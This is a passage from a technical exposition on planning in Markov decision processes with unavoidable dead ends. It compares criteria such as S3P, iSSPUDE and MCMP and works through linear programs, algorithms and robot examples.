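Triangle-tireworld and exploding-blocksworld, also from the competition, have no proper policy. Without discounting, value iteration and LRTDP never converged. With a discount factor above 0.95 in triangle-tireworld and above 0.3 in exploding-blocksworld, both algorithms found the same policies as GPCI, while RFF did not reach the maximum goal probability. Discounting succeeded because every failed state in these two families accumulates the same discounted cost, which acts as a uniform penalty for failure. A factor close enough to 1 makes this penalty large enough,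 but there is no way to know in advance how close it must be.

The last two families are grids that Teichteil-Königsbuch designed so that failures have different costs. In one, the goal can disappear when the agent crosses a door. Minimizing discounted cost achieved the maximum goal probability on this grid, as did RFF, but both had an unnecessarily high success-only cost. The other grid has the same surcharges, but its doors can close permanently, and the route through D3 and D4 is safer. Value iteration and LRTDP did not reach the maximum goal probability there, even with a discount factor above 0.99, and RFF did better than either.

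GPCI was also the fastest of the four on both grids, which Teichteil-Königsbuch attributes to the fact that it spends no time on the costs of failed runs. He built the grids to make discounting fail, so they show that it can fail but not how often it does in practice. Suitably tuned value iteration found a policy as good as GPCI's on all four competition problems.

### iSSPUDE against a large penalty

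Kolobov and colleagues tested whether it is faster to solve iSSPUDE with SHS or to assign a finite penalty D to failure and solve the result as a single SSP. With a large enough penalty, both methods produce the same policies. They used 6 problems from Exploding Blocks World and 15 from Drive, both planning competition domains. Both methods ran versions of LRTDP so that differences in running time would reflect the formulation rather than the search algorithm.

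With D = 500, the penalty method found a policy that was also optimal for iSSPUDE on every problem, and it was at least ten times faster. It usually needed much less memory too, though the difference was smaller on some problems where both methods visited nearly every reachable state.

The gap was widest on problems where the goal probability can reach 1. In a problem without dead ends, the only valid optimistic estimate for stage one is 1 in every state. This estimate is already correct, but FRET must rule out traps before accepting it. Since every action appears to preserve a goal probability of 1, the graph FRET examines contains every reachable state and every action. Dead ends reduce this work, but Kolobov and colleagues found that the graphs were still large enough to slow the search considerably.

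Kolobov and colleagues also checked whether the penalty method was fast only because the penalty, D = 500, was small. If each action at a dead end costs 1 and leaves the process where it is, an estimated cost that starts at 0 rises by 1 per update until it reaches D, so a very large D could require very many updates. Raising D to 5·10⁸ changed the running times on the same 21 problems by at most a factor of 1.5. The search used heuristics that identified most dead ends and immediately set their cost to D. When the researchers turned these heuristics off, running times rose by orders of magnitude.

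The two sets of experiments seem to disagree on whether separating probability from cost makes planning faster or slower because they compared different things. GPCI starts P* from 0 and never has to look for traps, and its grids were small enough to list every state. SHS avoids listing every state but spends time checking for traps. For a problem that fits in memory, GPCI is the simpler choice and needs no penalty. For a larger one, the 2012 results support using a finite penalty with good dead-end detection, provided one can choose a large enough D. In 2017, Trevizan and colleagues still complained that existing methods for combining the two objectives lacked either theoretical robustness or practical efficiency.

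### Frozen Lake and the cost of stopping after stage one

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues arrived at the same construction from probabilistic model checking, a field that computes the probability of events in systems with random behavior. They do not cite the papers on S3P and iSSPUDE, and write that to their knowledge no earlier work on planning with several objectives had formally covered the problem. But when every action costs 1, their algorithm solves the same reweighted SSP as GPCI and IVI.

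The motivating example is Frozen Lake, a standard test problem in which a robot crosses slippery ice to reach a target without falling into a hole. If it tries to move right, it may slide up or down instead. Model checkers such as Storm can find a max-prob policy, but on one grid Storm's policy took an average of 345 steps in successful runs, while another policy with the same goal probability took 34.

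Storm's policy sent the robot around a 6-by-3 area on the left of the grid until a slip carried it out. This is a milder form of the waiting problem. The policy still attains the maximum goal probability because the ice eventually moves the robot on, but it wastes hundreds of steps. The better policy also takes longer than the shortest path, which has 10 steps. At a cell above a hole, moving right could make the robot slide into the hole, so it keeps moving up and coming back until a slip takes it to the right.

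Busatto-Gaston and colleagues then generated 100 random 10-by-10 grids and compared the average number of steps in successful runs. The table shows the results for four of the grids.

| Highest goal probability | Shortest path | Steps after both stages | Steps with Storm's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 9 | 76.48 | 76.48 |
| 0.52 | 18 | 299.75 | 629.16 |
| 0.91 | 10 | 11.49 | 5,879.63 |
| 0.91 | 5 | 12.89 | 149,357.57 |

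Storm's policy took at least twice as many steps as necessary on nine grids out of ten, ten times as many on 69%, and a thousand times as many on 23%. Storm was not used to minimize steps, so these figures measure the loss from stopping after stage one, not a defect in the software. The size of the loss depends on how a tool breaks ties between equally safe actions.

Existing software can solve the second stage. Storm can minimize the expected cost of reaching a target only if some policy is certain to reach it. Frozen Lake usually has no such policy, but the reweighted problem always does. A modeller can therefore run Storm to compute P*, construct the reweighted problem, and run Storm again to minimize cost.

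The method can also handle more than two objectives. A planner could first maximize the probability of avoiding unsafe states, then maximize the probability of reaching the goal, and finally minimize the time taken, deleting actions after each of the first two stages. This order would suit the climbers on Everest who care more about survival than the summit. The safety stage has no waiting problem, because a policy that avoids unsafe states forever meets the safety objective even if it never reaches the goal. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that, for this stage, every policy that uses only the kept actions is as safe as possible.

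### Tools from 2025 and 2026

Recent model checkers can answer some closely related questions. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) demonstrates two on Orchard, a game in which the players try to win before a raven reaches the orchard. The best strategy wins with probability 0.63. The first query is conditional and finds that the highest probability of winning is about 0.32, given that the raven at some point comes within one step of the orchard. The second finds the longest expected game among strategies that win at least 60% of the time.

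Neither type of query can replace the two stages. In a conditional query, the policy can influence how often the condition occurs. If the condition is success and the quantity is cost, the best answer may be a policy that rarely succeeds but does so at low cost, like a3 in the worked example. The query with a minimum winning probability controls the risk, but it averages the length of the game over losses as well as wins. *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (2026) answers conditional queries faster. To decide whether the highest conditional probability exceeds a threshold λ, it constructs a reward that depends on λ and checks whether the highest expected total reward is above 0. This method does not prioritize the probability of the condition either.

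Stage one is harder when the planner does not know the transition probabilities. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) studies how to learn the highest goal probability with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. "MEC-free" means that the MDP has no maximal end components, which are sets of states that a policy can remain in forever. This rules out the waiting action and any similar loop. The paper also notes that maximizing goal probability ignores path length, so a planner that learns P* this way still needs a second stage to find a cheap policy.

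*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* ranks several costs in order of priority. Some add up along a run, as fuel does, and others record only the worst value reached, such as the highest temperature. The method requires strictly positive costs and a policy that is certain to succeed, so it does not apply directly to problems with unavoidable dead ends. It could still replace step 4, because the reweighted problem has such a policy. By the cancellation argument, successful runs keep their relative probabilities, so each expected cost in the reweighted problem would equal its average over successful runs in the original. A planner could then minimize fuel among the max-prob policies and use peak temperature to break ties.

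## Computing the plan when failed runs count too

The reweighted problem behind S3P removes failed runs before costs are added up, so it cannot give the all-runs cost that MCMP minimizes. Trevizan and colleagues solve MCMP by linear programming, which finds values for variables that maximize or minimize a weighted sum, subject to constraints on other weighted sums. Here, the variables represent how often a policy takes each action.

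### Occupation measures

The occupation measure x(s, a) of a policy is the expected number of times that a run takes action a in state s. Consider again the robot that can only push the door, where each push opens it with probability 0.5, jams it with probability 0.1 and leaves it shut with probability 0.4. The robot always makes a first push, makes a second with probability 0.4 and a third with probability 0.16, so

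x(shut, push) = 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.4) = 1.67

This number gives both quantities that MCMP ranks. At a cost of 1 per push, the expected cost is 1.67. Since each push opens the door half the time, the goal probability is 0.5 × 1.67, or 5/6. The appendix of *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* describes x as the probability of choosing an action, with values between 0 and 1. This description is correct only when a run can take the action at most once.

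For any policy with finite occupation measures, the expected cost is

Σ x(s, a) C(s, a)

and the goal probability is the sum of x(s, a) T(s, a, g) over all states, actions and goals g. Both are weighted sums of the same variables. The policy can also be read off from x, since in state s it takes action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, b) over all actions b available there.

Optimizing over these counts goes back to a 1963 paper by d'Epenoux on production and inventory. Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues (2016) explain why it suits problems with more than one objective in *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. A planner that computes expected costs from each state, as value iteration does, needs a separate set of values for each objective, and all the sets must describe the same policy. Enforcing this means multiplying unknown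 action probabilities by unknown values, which makes the problem non-convex and intractable at all but the smallest sizes. With occupation measures, one set of variables is enough for any number of objectives.

### Flow into and out of a state

Not every set of numbers is the occupation measure of some policy. A robot can't push a door ten times if it never gets to the door. Flow constraints rule out such cases by treating probability as a fluid. One unit enters at the start state, actions carry it from state to state, and some of it arrives at a goal. For each state s, define

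in(s) = Σ x(s′, a) T(s′, a, s)

out(s) = Σ x(s, a)

where the first sum runs over all states s′ and their actions, and the second over the actions available in s. Here in(s) is the expected number of times a run enters s from an earlier step, and out(s) is the expected number of times it acts there. In a problem with a proper policy, the two are equal at every state except the start, where out exceeds in by 1, and the goals, where the flow ends.

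Dead ends break this balance. Suppose the robot's only action at the jammed door is to try again, which leaves it where it is. If x is the number of attempts and f is the flow arriving from the shut door, balance requires x = f + x, so f must be 0. A finite occupation measure can satisfy this equation only if the robot never jams the door. When every policy risks a dead end, a linear program with strict balance has no solution.

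One repair adds an extra outlet to each state for flow from abandoned runs and penalizes each unit that uses it. The total flow through these outlets equals the probability of failing. Trevizan and colleagues did this in 2016, and their paper ends by sketching a version without a penalty, which first maximizes the probability of reaching the goal and then minimizes cost with that probability as a constraint. The 2017 paper on MCMP developed this version into a pair of linear programs.

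### The two linear programs

The first program finds pmax:

maximize Σ in(g) over the goals g

subject to

- out(s0) − in(s0) ≤ 1
- out(s) − in(s) ≤ 0 for every other state that is not a goal
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

The second finds the cheapest policy that attains it:

minimize Σ x(s, a) C(s, a)

subject to the same constraints and

- Σ in(g) = pmax

The second program replaces strict balance with inequalities. A state may send out less flow than it receives, but not more, and the difference vanishes at no cost. This is how the program stops counting the cost of a failed run. Once flow reaches the jammed door, further attempts would add to the total cost without bringing more flow to the goal, so the cheapest solution has none.

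### Solving a problem with four states

Suppose a robot in a yard has to get into a building. The four states are the yard, the door, inside (the goal) and stuck (a dead end).

| State | Action | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yard | ramp | 2 | door 0.4, stuck 0.6 |
| Yard | window | 4 | inside 1/3, stuck 2/3 |
| Yard | chute | 1 | inside 0.3, stuck 0.7 |
| Door | push | 2 | inside 0.5, door 0.4, stuck 0.1 |
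| Stuck | struggle | 1 | stuck 1 |

Write r, w, c, p and z for the occupation measures of ramp, window, chute, push and struggle. The first program is

maximize w/3 + 0.3c + 0.5p

subject to

- yard: r + w + c ≤ 1
- door: p ≤ 0.4r + 0.4p
- stuck: z ≤ 0.6r + 2w/3 + 0.7c + 0.1p + z
- r, w, c, p, z ≥ 0

The z on each side of the third constraint cancels, so this constraint always holds. The second constraint simplifies to p ≤ 2r/3. Half of the pushing flow goes inside, so the ramp contributes at most r/3 to the goal flow, and the objective is at most

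r/3 + w/3 + 0.3c

When r + w + c is at most 1, the maximum is 1/3, so pmax = 1/3. Attaining it requires c = 0, r + w = 1 and p = 2r/3. The ramp, the window and any random mixture of the two attain this maximum, but the chute falls short by 1/30.

The second program minimizes

2r + 4w + c + 2p + z

under the same constraints and w/3 + 0.3c + 0.5p = 1/3. Only the solutions just listed satisfy the new equation. Substituting p = 2r/3 turns the cost into

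10r/3 + 4w + z

The minimum is 10/3, reached at r = 1 and p = 2/3 with all other variables 0. The MCMP policy takes the ramp and then pushes until the door opens or the robot is stuck. Of the one unit of flow, 0.6 vanishes after the ramp and 1/15 after pushing, a total of 2/3, and the remaining 1/3 gets inside.

The ramp and window policies have the same costs as policies A and B in the earlier comparison of MCMP with S3P. The ramp's success-only cost is 2 + 10/3 = 16/3 and the window's is 4, so S3P would choose the window.

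### Why flow vanishes only in dead ends

The constraints alone allow flow to vanish anywhere, including the yard. If the second program did not fix the goal flow, its minimum-cost solution would set every variable to 0, which describes a robot that gives up at the start. Fixing the goal flow at pmax ensures that flow vanishes only in dead ends. Suppose an amount v vanishes in a state s that is not a dead end. Some policy reaches the goal from s with probability P*(s) > 0. Sending the missing flow along that policy would add v × P*(s) to the goal flow without violating any constraint of the first program. The goal flow would then exceed pmax, which is impossible because pmax is the maximum. For example, if 0.1 vanished at the door, the goal flow would be 0.1 × 5/6 lower than if that flow had followed such a policy.

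Kolobov and colleagues interpret 1 − P*(s) as the smallest probability of running into a dead end from s. Exactly 1 − pmax of the flow therefore vanishes in every solution of the second program, and the solutions differ only in the cost of the flow before it reaches the goal or a dead end. If the required goal flow were below pmax, some flow could vanish in states from which the goal is still reachable.

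*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* uses the same inequalities to calculate how many disturbances break a policy, and requires a minimum flow into the states where the adversary has won. Letting flow disappear without penalty is reasonable there for a different reason: the adversary can stop interfering at any time without penalty.

Loops of free actions cause less trouble in the second program than in S3P's second stage. Suppose the robot could wait in the yard at zero cost. Waiting would add the same amount to in(yard) and out(yard), so the constraints would allow any amount of it. But 1/3 of the flow must still get inside, so a policy that waits forever is not a solution. At worst, a solver could return a policy that waits a random number of times before taking the ramp, which has the same goal probability and cost as taking it immediately.

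A solution may also be random in other ways. If the window cost 10/3, it would tie with the ramp, and a solver could return any mixture of the two. But there is always a solution with one fixed action per state. Any random policy here is equivalent to a mixture of fixed ones, and the mixture's goal probability is their average. This average equals pmax only if every policy in the mixture attains pmax. At least one of those policies costs no more than the mixture, so that policy is also a solution. Solvers based on the simplex method, which moves between corner points of the set of solutions, return a fixed policy directly.

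Rounding pmax needs some care because the second program takes the result of the first as an exact requirement. Entering pmax as 0.3334 would leave the second program with no solution. Entering 0.3333 gives a solution, but one that takes the chute in about one run in a thousand, because the slightly lower requirement allows a cheaper, less safe action.

### What each criterion needs from the first stage

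MCMP uses only one number from its first stage, the goal probability pmax at the start state. S3P's second stage uses P* to select actions and to reweight their outcomes. Any max-prob policy might have the lowest success-only cost, so S3P may need P* in every state that some max-prob policy can visit.

In the yard example, S3P therefore needs the values 1/3 for the yard and 5/6 for the door. A planner solving MCMP could finish its first stage with the window policy alone if an upper bound showed that no other policy does better than 1/3. The difference is small here but can become large. A task with ten successive choices between two equally safe options has 1,024 max-prob policies. MCMP's first stage needs to find only one of them and prove that no policy has a higher goal probability. The second stage may explore others, but it can ignore those whose cost already looks too high.

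For a problem small enough to compute P* everywhere, there is a simpler route to the MCMP policy that uses no linear program. The planner keeps only the actions that preserve P*, as in S3P, but leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives dead ends a value of 0. It then solves

K(s) = min over the kept actions a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) K(s′) ]

At the door this gives K = 2 + 0.4K, so K = 10/3. In the yard, the ramp costs 2 + 0.4 × 10/3 = 10/3 and the window costs 4, so the result agrees with the second program. Like GPCI, this method needs positive costs to rule out waiting forever.

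### Growing the program with i-dual

A linear program for the whole problem has a variable for every action in every state, which is too many when the state space is large. The search algorithm i-dual, which Trevizan and colleagues introduced in 2016, builds the program piece by piece. They designed it for constrained SSPs, in which a planner minimizes one expected cost while keeping others below fixed limits. It works as follows:

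1. Start with a program that contains only the start state. States the search has discovered but not yet expanded form the fringe.
2. Solve the program, treating each fringe state as a temporary goal. Flow that arrives there is charged an estimate of the cost still to come.
3. Expand every fringe state that receives flow, by adding its actions and the states they lead to.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no flow reaches the fringe.

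For MCMP, each fringe state needs optimistic estimates of its goal probability and its remaining cost. The first program uses only the probability estimates, while the second uses both and requires an estimated goal flow of at least pmax.

In the yard example, suppose the planner can detect that a stuck robot is in a dead end but has only the weakest estimates for the door, a goal probability of 1 and a remaining cost of 0. After expanding the yard, the first program puts all the flow on the ramp and estimates a goal probability of 0.4. Flow now reaches the door, so i-dual expands it, and the estimate falls to the correct 1/3. If the second program also starts from the yard with these estimates, its first solution takes the ramp a third of the time and the chute otherwise, at an estimated cost of 4/3, because the ramp's overestimated goal probability offsets the chute's lower one. Expanding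 the door corrects the overestimate, and the next solution is the ramp policy, at a cost of 10/3.

Trevizan and colleagues prove that i-dual finds an optimal policy when all the estimates are optimistic. Using other estimates can speed up the search but may exclude the best plan. If the planner estimated the door's goal probability as 0.8 instead of 5/6, the ramp's estimated success probability would be 0.32. The first program would still return 1/3, from the window, but the second would reject the ramp as too risky and return the window policy at a cost of 4.

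Many standard heuristics use the cost of the cheapest path to the goal, assuming that every action turns out well. Under MCMP, this estimate is not always safe, because it can exceed a policy's all-runs cost. Without the chute, the cheapest path from the yard costs 4 by either route, but the all-runs cost of the ramp policy is 10/3, because most of its runs end after a cost of only 2.

The 2016 experiments compared i-dual with solving the full program at once. They used constrained problems with a penalty of 1,000 for dead ends, so they measure the benefit of the search but not its speed on MCMP. On the smallest Exploding Blocks World problem, i-dual with optimistic estimates explored 3,466 states on average and took 9.7 seconds. The full program covered 342,650 states and took 849.2 seconds. On elevator scheduling problems with one elevator, all of which had fewer than 40,000 reachable states,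 the full program was usually the better choice. Someone with a problem of that size can write out both MCMP programs and give them to a standard solver.

### When MCMP is faster to compute

In their 2017 experiments, Trevizan and colleagues found that the largest speed-up over the state of the art was one order of magnitude. MCMP's speed-up over S3P should vary by problem, depending on how many policies tie for safest and how well the heuristics guide the search.

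Problems with many equally safe policies favor MCMP. In Exploding Blocks World, a robot rearranges blocks that may explode and destroy whatever is beneath them. Harmless moves can often be reordered, or unnecessary ones added, without changing the goal probability, so many policies are equally safe but some are longer than necessary. An S3P planner may have to establish P* across all of them, while an MCMP planner needs only pmax and can then use its cost estimates to search for short plans.

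In Triangle Tireworld, the balance would depend on where the spare tires are, because the car can carry only one spare and only some towns supply them. If spares are plentiful, many routes may be equally safe, which again favors MCMP.

MCMP could lose its advantage if only one long detour has enough spares. Few policies then tie for safest, so S3P has little extra work to do. The heuristics also give poor guidance, because an estimate that assumes everything turns out well favors the short route. A search that relies on them may expand many states along that route before the risk shows up, and i-dual has to solve another linear program after each round of expansion.

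Speed has no bearing on which cost a modeller should minimize, since MCMP and S3P answer different questions and can select different policies.

### Faster planners since 2017

Later work has sped up the algorithms for ordinary SSPs, which S3P's second stage can use, and those for constrained SSPs, which MCMP relies on. LRTDP, a standard algorithm for ordinary SSPs, updates a state's expected cost by evaluating every action available there, even those that earlier updates showed to be poor. Schmalz and Trevizan (2024), in *Efficient Constraint Generation for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, introduced CG-iLAO*, which initially gives each state only the actions that look best and adds another only when it would lower the state's current expected cost. In their tests, CG-iLAO* was up to eight times as fast as LRTDP.

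Schmalz and Trevizan note that their approach is compatible with S3P, but they tested it only with a finite penalty for dead ends. Even an eightfold speedup of S3P's second stage would not shorten the first stage, which computes P*.

*Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) replaces i-dual's growing linear program with a series of ordinary SSPs. Its algorithm, CARL, multiplies each secondary cost by a weight, adds the result to the main cost, solves the resulting SSP, and adjusts the weights according to how far the policy is from the limits. When the weights settle, it combines the policies that tie for best into one that meets the limits. CARL needed only 6.7 SSPs per problem on average and solved 1,264 of 1,290 test instances, compared with 808 for the best earlier methods, i-dual and its successor i²-dual.

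CARL could in principle also handle the second stage of MCMP, with failure as the secondary cost and 1 − pmax as its limit. The weight on failure would then act as a dead-end penalty, and CARL would have to find a weight large enough to make every max-prob policy better than the alternatives. In the yard, the ramp costs 7/3 more than the chute and its failure probability is 1/30 lower, so the weight would have to be more than 70.

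However, MCMP may not be the kind of problem on which CARL does best. In tests involving a printer with unreliable components, CARL was far ahead when the limit on how many components could fail was loose. When the limit was zero and there was no restriction on how often components could be used, CARL took 100.7 seconds with its faster heuristic, compared with 42.1 for i-dual and 29.5 for i²-dual. Schmalz and Trevizan attribute this to CARL's heuristics, which ignore the limits. MCMP sets the limit on failure as low as any policy can achieve, so it resembles the cases in which CARL was slower. Schmalz and Trevizan did not test CARL on MCMP, and they handled dead ends with finite penalties.

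## What the plan does about dead ends

Both lexicographic criteria treat a dead end as a state with goal probability 0. This is enough when a plan can avoid every dead end. When it cannot, the criteria do not specify what to do after a failure or distinguish a harmless failure from a disastrous one.

### Avoidable dead ends

If pmax is 1, every max-prob policy avoids all dead ends. If action costs are also positive, the plan is the proper policy with the lowest expected cost, as in an ordinary SSP. For example, at the door with the jamming lock and the crank, the robot turns the crank at a cost of 3, even though pushing costs only 1.67 on average before the door opens or jams.

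Whether a dead end is avoidable depends on where the run starts. A robot in a corridor can keep away from a slippery staircase, but one that starts on the stairs may fall whatever it does. Kolobov and colleagues therefore require a known start state in their model of avoidable dead ends. If someone moves the robot onto the stairs, a policy that covers only the states the robot was expected to visit has no action there, but a policy computed for all states still gives it the best remaining chance of reaching the goal.

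### After an unavoidable failure

When pmax is below 1, the plan keeps the total probability of entering a dead end as low as possible, at 1 − pmax. Once a run enters a dead end, every action leaves the goal probability at 0, so all actions tie on the first objective. They also tie on the second. Teichteil-Königsbuch, like Kolobov and colleagues, sets the success-only cost to 0 by convention wherever the goal probability is 0, and MCMP no longer includes costs at that point.

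Suppose a stuck robot can either switch itself off or struggle at a cost of 1 per step until its battery dies. Under both S3P and MCMP, switching off is no better than struggling. The algorithms usually return no action for this state. IVI and SHS, the two algorithms for iSSPUDE, produce policies only for states that are not dead ends. In the linear program for MCMP, every occupation measure at a dead end is 0, so the solution does not specify an action there either. Software that needs an action for every state may then use an arbitrary default, such as the first action in a list.

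The convention of giving dead ends a cost of 0 can also cause errors. Goals have the same cost, so a program that compares only costs could choose actions that lead to a dead end.

The simplest remedy is a separate failure procedure. The first stage of S3P identifies the dead ends, so a controller can check whether P* is 0 at the current state and, if so, stop the robot and call for help. This check does not cover states with a tiny chance of success, where the robot keeps following the plan.

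### Harmless failures and disasters

Suppose a delivery vehicle can take a valley road or a ridge road, and each gets it to its destination with probability 0.9. A failed trip ends at a closed gate on the valley road, but with the vehicle sliding off a cliff on the ridge road. A trip costs 5 by the valley and 4 by the ridge, whether or not it succeeds. The ridge therefore has the lower success-only cost and the lower all-runs cost, so S3P and MCMP both choose it. If the vehicle is worth 1,000, this choice saves 1 per trip but loses an average of 100 per trip in wrecked vehicles.

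The more destructive option can also rank higher when the probabilities differ. If the ridge road failed 9% of the time and the valley road 10%, the ridge road would rank higher on the first objective, whatever the vehicle was worth.

Charging a single penalty D for every dead end does not change the choice between the two roads. All max-prob policies fail equally often, so with the penalty each has an expected cost of

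Kall(π) + (1 − pmax) × D

The second term is the same for all of them. In the example, it adds 0.1D to both roads, so the ridge is still better by 1. The size of D matters only when comparing them with policies that have a lower goal probability.

This formula also shows that a very large penalty reproduces MCMP's lexicographic criterion, not iSSPUDE's. Kolobov and colleagues state as a theorem that, above some threshold, the finite-penalty problem has exactly the same optimal policies as iSSPUDE. In their proof sketch, they explain why a large penalty excludes every policy that is not max-prob, but they do not compare the policies that remain. The penalty method ranks those by all-runs cost, as MCMP does, whereas iSSPUDE uses success-only cost. In the yard problem, the ramp has an expected cost of 10/3 + 2D/3 and the window 4 + 2D/3, so the penalty method chooses the ramp for every D above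 70, while iSSPUDE chooses the window. The penalty method and iSSPUDE did agree in Kolobov and colleagues' experiments.

### How the model records costs

Suppose an action reaches the goal with probability 0.9 at a cost of 1, and a dead end with probability 0.1 at a cost of 101. Its average cost is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 101 = 11

In Teichteil-Königsbuch's model, where costs can depend on the outcome, the success-only cost is 1, because the cost of 101 occurs only in failed runs. Kolobov and colleagues allow only one cost per action, C(s, a). A modeller who enters the average of 11 gets a success-only cost of 11, because the model then assigns that cost to every successful run. MCMP gives 11 in both models.

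The difference can change the plan. If another action reaches the goal with the same probability and always costs 5, S3P chooses the first action when costs depend on the outcome and the second when they are averaged over outcomes. Replacing outcome costs with their average is harmless in an ordinary SSP, and modellers may do it in a problem with dead ends without noticing that it changes the success-only cost.

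An action's average cost can be far from its cost when it succeeds. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that looks for an object in one place. In the morning it finds the object with probability 0.3, and a search takes 55 seconds on average. In the late afternoon the probability is 0.6 and the average is 33 seconds. Searches are shorter in the afternoon because fewer of them continue until the robot gives up. If successful searches take equally long at both times of day, and unsuccessful ones do too, a success takes about 4 seconds and a failure about 77. A model with one cost per action would assign 55 seconds to a successful morning search instead of about 4.

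For S3P, someone whose software accepts only one cost per action can split the action in two. In the first example, the action would cost 1 and lead either to the goal or to a new "breaking" state. The only action in that state would cost 100 and lead to the dead end. This restores the success-only cost of 1. Splitting the action gives the wrong answer for MCMP because the breaking state is itself a dead end. Costs would stop accumulating there, and the total would fall from 11 to 1. The modeller should instead keep the action whole and enter its average cost.

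### Charging for damage

Under MCMP, the modeller can include damage in the cost of the action that causes it. A wreck costing 1,000 adds 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 to the ridge road's all-runs cost, raising it to 104. The valley road still costs 5, so MCMP now chooses it.

If costs depend on the outcome, the same charge has no effect on S3P, because only failed runs incur it. If the modeller averages it into the action's cost, it does affect S3P, but only through runs that take the action and still reach the goal.

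MCMP excludes costs incurred after the first dead end, so any later damage must be charged in full at that point. Suppose the vehicle's brakes fail on a hill and it can no longer reach its destination. The driver can steer into a gravel bed, causing 50 in damage, or continue downhill and lose the whole vehicle. MCMP does not distinguish between these choices because both come after the brakes fail.

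To fix this, the modeller can solve a second planning problem that starts from the dead ends and has safe final states as goals. Let W(d) be the lowest expected cost, including damage, of bringing the vehicle to a safe stop from dead end d. To solve MCMP without a linear program, the modeller gives each dead end d the value W(d) instead of 0. In the linear program, the modeller adds Σ T(s, a, d) W(d) to the cost of each action outside the dead ends. The solution to the second problem also provides the instructions that the original plan lacked, which in this example are to steer into the gravel.

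Separate penalties for different types of failure are a simpler version of the same idea. Suppose a harmless failure carries a penalty of Dh and a wreck a penalty of Dw, and let q be the probability that a policy ends in a wreck. A max-prob policy then has an expected penalty of

(1 − pmax) × Dh + q × (Dw − Dh)

Only the second part varies between max-prob policies, so the choice depends on how much worse a wreck is than a harmless failure. With Dh = 10 and Dw = 1,000, the valley road costs 6 and the ridge road costs 104.

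Robot planners have used similar penalties for tasks with several parts. *This Time the Robot Settles for a Cost* (Lahijanian, Almagor and colleagues, 2015) describes a planner that calculates the cost of violating a task from the user's costs for individual conditions and searches for the route that best satisfies the task.

### An objective for failed runs

A planner can also rank failed runs by what they achieve. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (2015), consider a security robot that has to check every office in a building. One closed door makes the full task impossible, but the operator still wants the robot to check the other offices. Their planner ranks policies by three quantities, in this order:

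1. the probability of completing the whole task
2. the expected progress toward completing it
3. the expected cost.

After the robot finds a closed door, every option has probability 0 of completing the whole task. Progress breaks the tie, so the plan still has instructions for the rest of the run.

The user describes the task in co-safe linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for conditions on what happens over time. "Co-safe" means a finite run is enough to complete the task. The planner translates the description into an automaton, a diagram whose states record which parts of the task the robot has done. It then plans over pairs of states, one from the robot's world and one from the automaton.

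Progress is a reduction in the distance to completion. In the 2019 version, the distance d is 0 when the task is complete, and otherwise

d(q) = min over the next automaton states q′ of [ d(q′) + log2( 2^n / m(q, q′) ) ]

Here n is the number of conditions the automaton tracks. Each can be true or false, which gives 2^n combinations, and m(q, q′) is the number of combinations that move the automaton from q to q′. Suppose the robot must visit three rooms and avoid a fourth location, so that n is 4. With one room left, 8 of the 16 combinations complete the task, and the distance is log2(16/8) = 1. The distance is 2 with two rooms left and 3 with three, so each new room counts as one unit of progress. The planner counts only reductions in distance that the automaton cannot later reverse, so the robot cannot keep gaining progress by going in circles.

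The planner measures distance on the automaton, which describes the task, so a closed door does not change the distance. The robot can still reduce it by visiting another room. If the planner measured distance on the map, the distance would become infinite at the first closed door and could no longer guide the robot.

The 2015 version used 1/m(q, q′) in place of the logarithm. For the same task, this gives distances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 with three, two and one rooms left. Lacerda and colleagues describe the two versions as qualitatively equivalent because they order the states in the same way. But the planner maximizes expected progress, which also depends on the size of each step. Suppose one of the three doors is closed, and the robot can either visit one room for certain or take a 60% chance of visiting two and otherwise visit none. Under the newer formula, expected progress is 1 for the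 sure visit and 1.2 for the gamble, so the planner would choose the gamble. Under the older one, the values are 0.25 and 0.225, so it would choose the sure visit.

The 2015 paper tested the planner on a simulated office with six rooms. The robot had to visit three of them without entering a location where it might block a fire exit. Each door was open with probability 0.9. One direct route carried a 20% chance of entering the forbidden location, so the planner chose a detour. When the robot found a closed door, it went to the nearest unvisited room. The robot completed the task with probability 0.729, which is 0.9³. The expected time was 13.8 minutes for successful runs, 6.42 minutes for failed ones and 11.8 minutes overall.

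The second objective adds about 0.26 rooms per run. The robot visits an average of 2.7 rooms if it continues after each closed door, compared with 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 2.44, if it stops at the first one. In failed runs alone, continuing raises the average from 0.93 rooms to 1.89.

The third objective counts costs until no further progress is possible, so it includes the time a robot spends on the remaining rooms after the whole task has become impossible. Lacerda and colleagues describe their work as an extension of S3P and iSSPUDE, but their cost also covers failed runs. If the task has a single destination, progress is possible for exactly as long as the robot can still reach it. The planner then minimizes the all-runs cost among max-prob policies, the criterion that Trevizan and colleagues named MCMP two years later.

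The first implementation computed the three objectives in sequence with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. It took about nine minutes on a problem with 21,222 states, mostly on the second and third objectives. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, in *Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications* (2015), cut this to about ten seconds. Their algorithm keeps a separate table of values for each objective and updates all three together. When two actions tie on one table, it compares them on the next. The research project behind the planner also used its model of navigation and tasks on real robots, which ran for more than eight months in total.

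Progress measures only completed work, so a robot that checks two offices and then falls down the stairs ranks above one that checks a single office and returns intact, if both had the same chance of completing the task. Progress also cannot distinguish the valley road from the ridge road, because a failed delivery makes no progress on either. For the vehicle, a better second objective would be the probability that it ends the run undamaged. With that objective, the planner would choose the valley road and, after a failure, favor whatever kept the vehicle safe.

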